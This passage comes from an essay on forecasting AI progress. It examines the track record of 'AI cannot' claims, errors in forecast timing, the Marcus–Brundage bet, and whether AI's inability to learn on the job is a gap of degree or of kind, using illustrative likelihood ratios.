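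Only eight raters took part, and they reported how they expected to change their minds. Nobody can check those expectations until the questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that it is still unclear how short-term accuracy relates to longer-term accuracy. The method also takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

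*All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out another weakness of a list of questions. People often disagree because they see the world differently, so the question that matters most to one may never occur to the other. Sotala and the reader who didn't count add-on memory as a breakthrough could have agreed on the probability of every product launch and still disagreed about what the launches meant.

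For a capability gap, each side could propose two or three observations. Both sides would then write down how probable each observation is if the gap is one of degree, and how probable it is if the gap is one of kind. The best observations to keep are those where the two sides give similar probabilities, the ratio between the two probabilities is far from 1, and either result could plausibly happen. An observation with a ratio of 50 is no use if it has a one in a thousand chance of occurring.

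### The record of "AI cannot" claims

A forecaster also needs a starting probability, and one place to look is what happened to earlier claims that AI couldn't do something.

The forecasting record seems to count heavily against sceptics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open maths problem such as one of the Millennium problems, seven problems with million-dollar prizes. Their median answer was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, researchers and the public had all expected slower progress. In August 2025 Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. Binder (2026),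 in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that only a few years ago people were mocking leading models for failing to multiply.

Other collections of forecasts give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers the most publicized predictions about what AI will do. Five of its forecasts had come due by September, and only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. With only five results, the true success rate could be anything from about 1% to 70%. In *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions about 2025 as correct.

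Deadlines explain much of the difference. Most things AI can't do in January it still can't do in December, so sceptics who say "not this year" are usually right. A claim that AI will "never" do something can only be settled by being proved wrong, so all the settled "never" claims are wrong. This would hold even if most of the "never" claims people had made were true.

A fairer count would include claims that are still standing and the number of years each has stood. Suppose, for illustration, that someone followed 40 claims for a combined 120 years and 24 of them failed. The failure rate would be 0.2 a year, which gives a new claim a 45% chance of failing within three years. Nobody seems to have made such a count for a fair sample.

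A fair sample would be hard to get. Sceptics tend to pick examples just beyond what current models can do, because nobody bothers to write about abilities that are obviously far out of reach. Models therefore master these examples sooner than they would a random selection of human abilities. Developers may also train on the published examples, and enthusiasts remember the claims that failed most embarrassingly. Todd's evidence is also biased, since it consists largely of benchmark scores and company revenue, which developers work hard to raise. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or the size of the economy.

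Even a perfect count of failed "AI cannot" claims would supply only one of the numbers in the forecast. The claim that AI can't solve ARC puzzles failed, but a new training method seems to have been largely responsible. The record of such claims therefore helps to estimate how soon gaps close by any means, but it is much less useful for estimating how many of them were differences of degree.

### Direction and timing

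A forecaster can be right that a gap will close and badly wrong about when. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 85 forecasters answered *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) and put the chance at 90%. No image model won the bet in 2023, but one did in 2025.

One failed forecast at 90% confidence doesn't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. But they had good reasons to expect a win eventually, and it's easy to let confidence that something will happen make you too confident about when. Suppose you were 95% sure that a model would win at some point, and your median estimate of the wait, if it did win, was 18 months. If a win was equally likely in any month until it happened, you should have given only a 35% chance of one within a year. You can avoid this mistake by writing down a probability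 for each of several dates, plus one for never.

Other optimists have made the same error. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That didn't happen, but by Todd's account AI solved one less than nine months after the deadline. The researchers who said 2054 were off by much more, although anyone who scored both forecasts at the end of 2025 would have marked McLau down.

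Sceptics get the timing wrong in the other direction. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three to one, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write on its own a number theory paper worthy of *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he conceded in August 2026, before any AI had written such a paper, because OpenAI's latest results led him to expect one very soon.

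His explanation matters for anyone who predicts that AI will take a long time to do a task because it lacks some ability. In 2025 the models knew far more than any mathematician but weren't producing good research, so Litt concluded that they lacked something important. Some of the missing abilities then arrived faster than he expected. Others turned out to be unnecessary, because the models could compensate with their unusual strengths. He still thinks they lack many of the skills that people use and can do only a small part of what mathematicians do, so he may have been right about the gap even though it didn't keep the models from doing the task.

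### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage made a public bet on these questions on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks involved. They describe four as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as requiring expert ability, and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient people.

| Level | Task |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions |
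| Ordinary adult | Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text |
| Ordinary adult | Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without hallucinating |
| Ordinary adult | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases |
| Expert | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description |
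| Exceptional | Write Pulitzer-level books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help |
| Exceptional | Write Oscar-level screenplays with little or no human help |
| Exceptional | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-level scientific discoveries with little or no human help |
| Exceptional | Convert written proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges that both accept will decide. The panel can count a task nobody has attempted if AI could feasibly do it with about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Using an entirely separate system for each task wouldn't count, but some tailoring is fine. After Litt objected,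 Brundage and Marcus narrowed the last task to proofs that rely mostly on mathematics already in formal libraries. The AI has to convert 20 papers and get all 20 right.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". Results from the next three months make that estimate look too low.

Later in September, Astra got a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that takes a human player a day or more. The score is good evidence on the video game task, though the ARC games are much smaller than most commercial ones.

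In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open maths problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete certificate from Lean, the proof-checking system. This is relevant to the last task, but the model was formalising its own proofs, and the task is to convert other people's. When the results came out, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, and a converter has to get that right. The task also requires 20 correct conversions out of 20, and a system that converts 95% of papers correctly has only a 36% chance of achieving that.

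Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000, so cost is no obstacle. The judges would still have to decide whether pure mathematics counts as scientific discovery and whether these results shift a paradigm. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous but may fit the terms less well because, as Marcus stresses, Alpöge guided the work for months. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) said the October results could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean with no generality at all. OpenAI had revealed too little about its method for outsiders to tell which.

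Even so, if the judges reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage has to win all eight of the other tasks. With an independent 90% chance on each, he would do that 43% of the time; with a 95% chance, 66% of the time. The bet's odds make sense for him only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91%. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. They also gave a 96% chance that more than two of the AI achievements Marcus had proposed would happen before 2030. The two forecasts are consistent because the second question has a lower bar and a later date.

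The bet is a good test of how fast AI is improving, but whoever wins, it won't show whether the gaps are differences of degree or of kind. Marcus would win even if AI could do seven of the tasks, and Brundage would win even if AI did eight by using the kind of hybrid system Marcus recommends.

### A live gap: learning on the job

New employees usually become much more useful over their first few months as they learn what their manager cares about, which files to trust and which of their own habits cause trouble. An AI agent can write notes and reread them, but the parameters of most language models stay fixed after training.

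A testable forecast about the gap might be that by the end of 2029, some AI agent, given the same instructions and feedback as a new office worker, will improve as much over 20 working days as the median worker does. To argue about whether the gap is one of degree or kind, we also need to specify a class of systems, and the natural choice is agents with fixed parameters that can keep and reread notes.

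On the degree view, such agents need only longer memories, better notes and more practice at long tasks. A good enough model could learn a job from its own records. On the kind view, notes can't capture what a model would learn through practice. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued this in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). He said nobody would learn the saxophone if each student got one try, was sent away after making a mistake, and was replaced by a student who had only written instructions based on that attempt. If he is right, closing the gap requires continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as it works without losing what it already knew.

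The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2. But the benchmark measures how good an agent is when it is deployed, and an agent could score 90% without learning from one project to the next. The rise shows that AI may become able to do a lot of paid work before it learns as people do, just as Litt's mathematicians found. It provides almost no evidence about whether fixed parameters are the obstacle.

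Epoch AI came closer to the question in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), which tested six models on tasks drawn from its own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Employees have had time to learn how Epoch works and contractors mostly haven't, so one would expect roughly these results from a capable system that can't learn on the job. One would also expect them from a system that just needs to be somewhat better at research. We can't tell from average scores which explanation is right, because they don't show whether a model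 did better on its twentieth task than on its first.

The test in which models play the same board game ten times measures improvement, and the recent gains on it favour the view that the gaps are differences of degree, if the models' parameters stayed fixed. But ten games is a very short task. *hurtling through 2026* proposes a harder test, predicting that AI won't match a top human player at an unfamiliar game after a similar amount of practice. Its August 2026 update reports that agents playing the card game Slay the Spire had won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one, even with a harness built for the game. The update estimates that a top human would do much better after 50 hours.

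80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. The best attempts to measure it include a simulated vending machine business, and a real cafe and shop run by AI managers. These would be good places to look for learning, since they last long enough to show whether a manager repeats its mistakes.

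If the gap is one of kind, the chance of closing it depends partly on research into continual learning. Training a network on new material has long tended to overwrite what it knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts, then tested it on unrelated questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, but by 11% when they updated only the small part of its memory most relevant to the new facts. Learning facts is much easier than learning a job, but the result suggests that if a new method is necessary, researchers have already made some progress towards one.

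The table turns the three results into likelihood ratios. The probabilities are illustrative, and they are less trustworthy because they were assigned after the results were known.

| Result | Probability if degree | Probability if kind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index rises to 41.3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| No model meets Epoch AI's standard | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Some models improve over ten board games | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

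Together they move even odds to 1.2 to 1 in favor of degree, or 55%. Suppose that a gap of degree has a 75% chance of closing by the end of 2029, and that suitable methods for closing a gap of kind arrive at a rate of 0.25 a year, which gives it a 53% chance. The overall chance that the gap closes by then is 65%. Leaving out Epoch's result would raise this forecast by about one point. Changing the rate of new methods to 0.1 or 0.5 a year would move it to 53% or 76%, so a forecaster should probably use any extra time to read about continual learning.

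Three observations would change the odds more than anything so far:

- By the end of June 2027, in an open family of models with fixed parameters, the largest keeps improving over 50 sessions of newly written games while the smaller ones level off.
- By the end of 2027, an employer such as Epoch AI gives a fixed-parameter agent 20 of its own tasks in a row, with feedback, and the agent does clearly better on the last five than a fresh copy does.
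- By the end of June 2028, a leading company releases an agent that updates its parameters as it works, and outside testers find that it learns a job much better than the same model with notes alone.

| Observation | Probability if degree | Probability if kind | Confidence in degree if it happens | Confidence in degree if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models keep improving | 0.6 | 0.2 | 78% | 38% |
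| Agent improves over 20 tasks | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75% | 43% |
| Updating parameters works much better | 0.2 | 0.5 | 32% | 66% |

The third would support the kind view, since the improvement would come from outside the class. But it would also mean that the missing method had been found. If that raised the chance of closing a gap of kind by the end of 2029 to 80%, the overall forecast would rise from 65% to 78%, even as confidence in the degree view fell to 32%.
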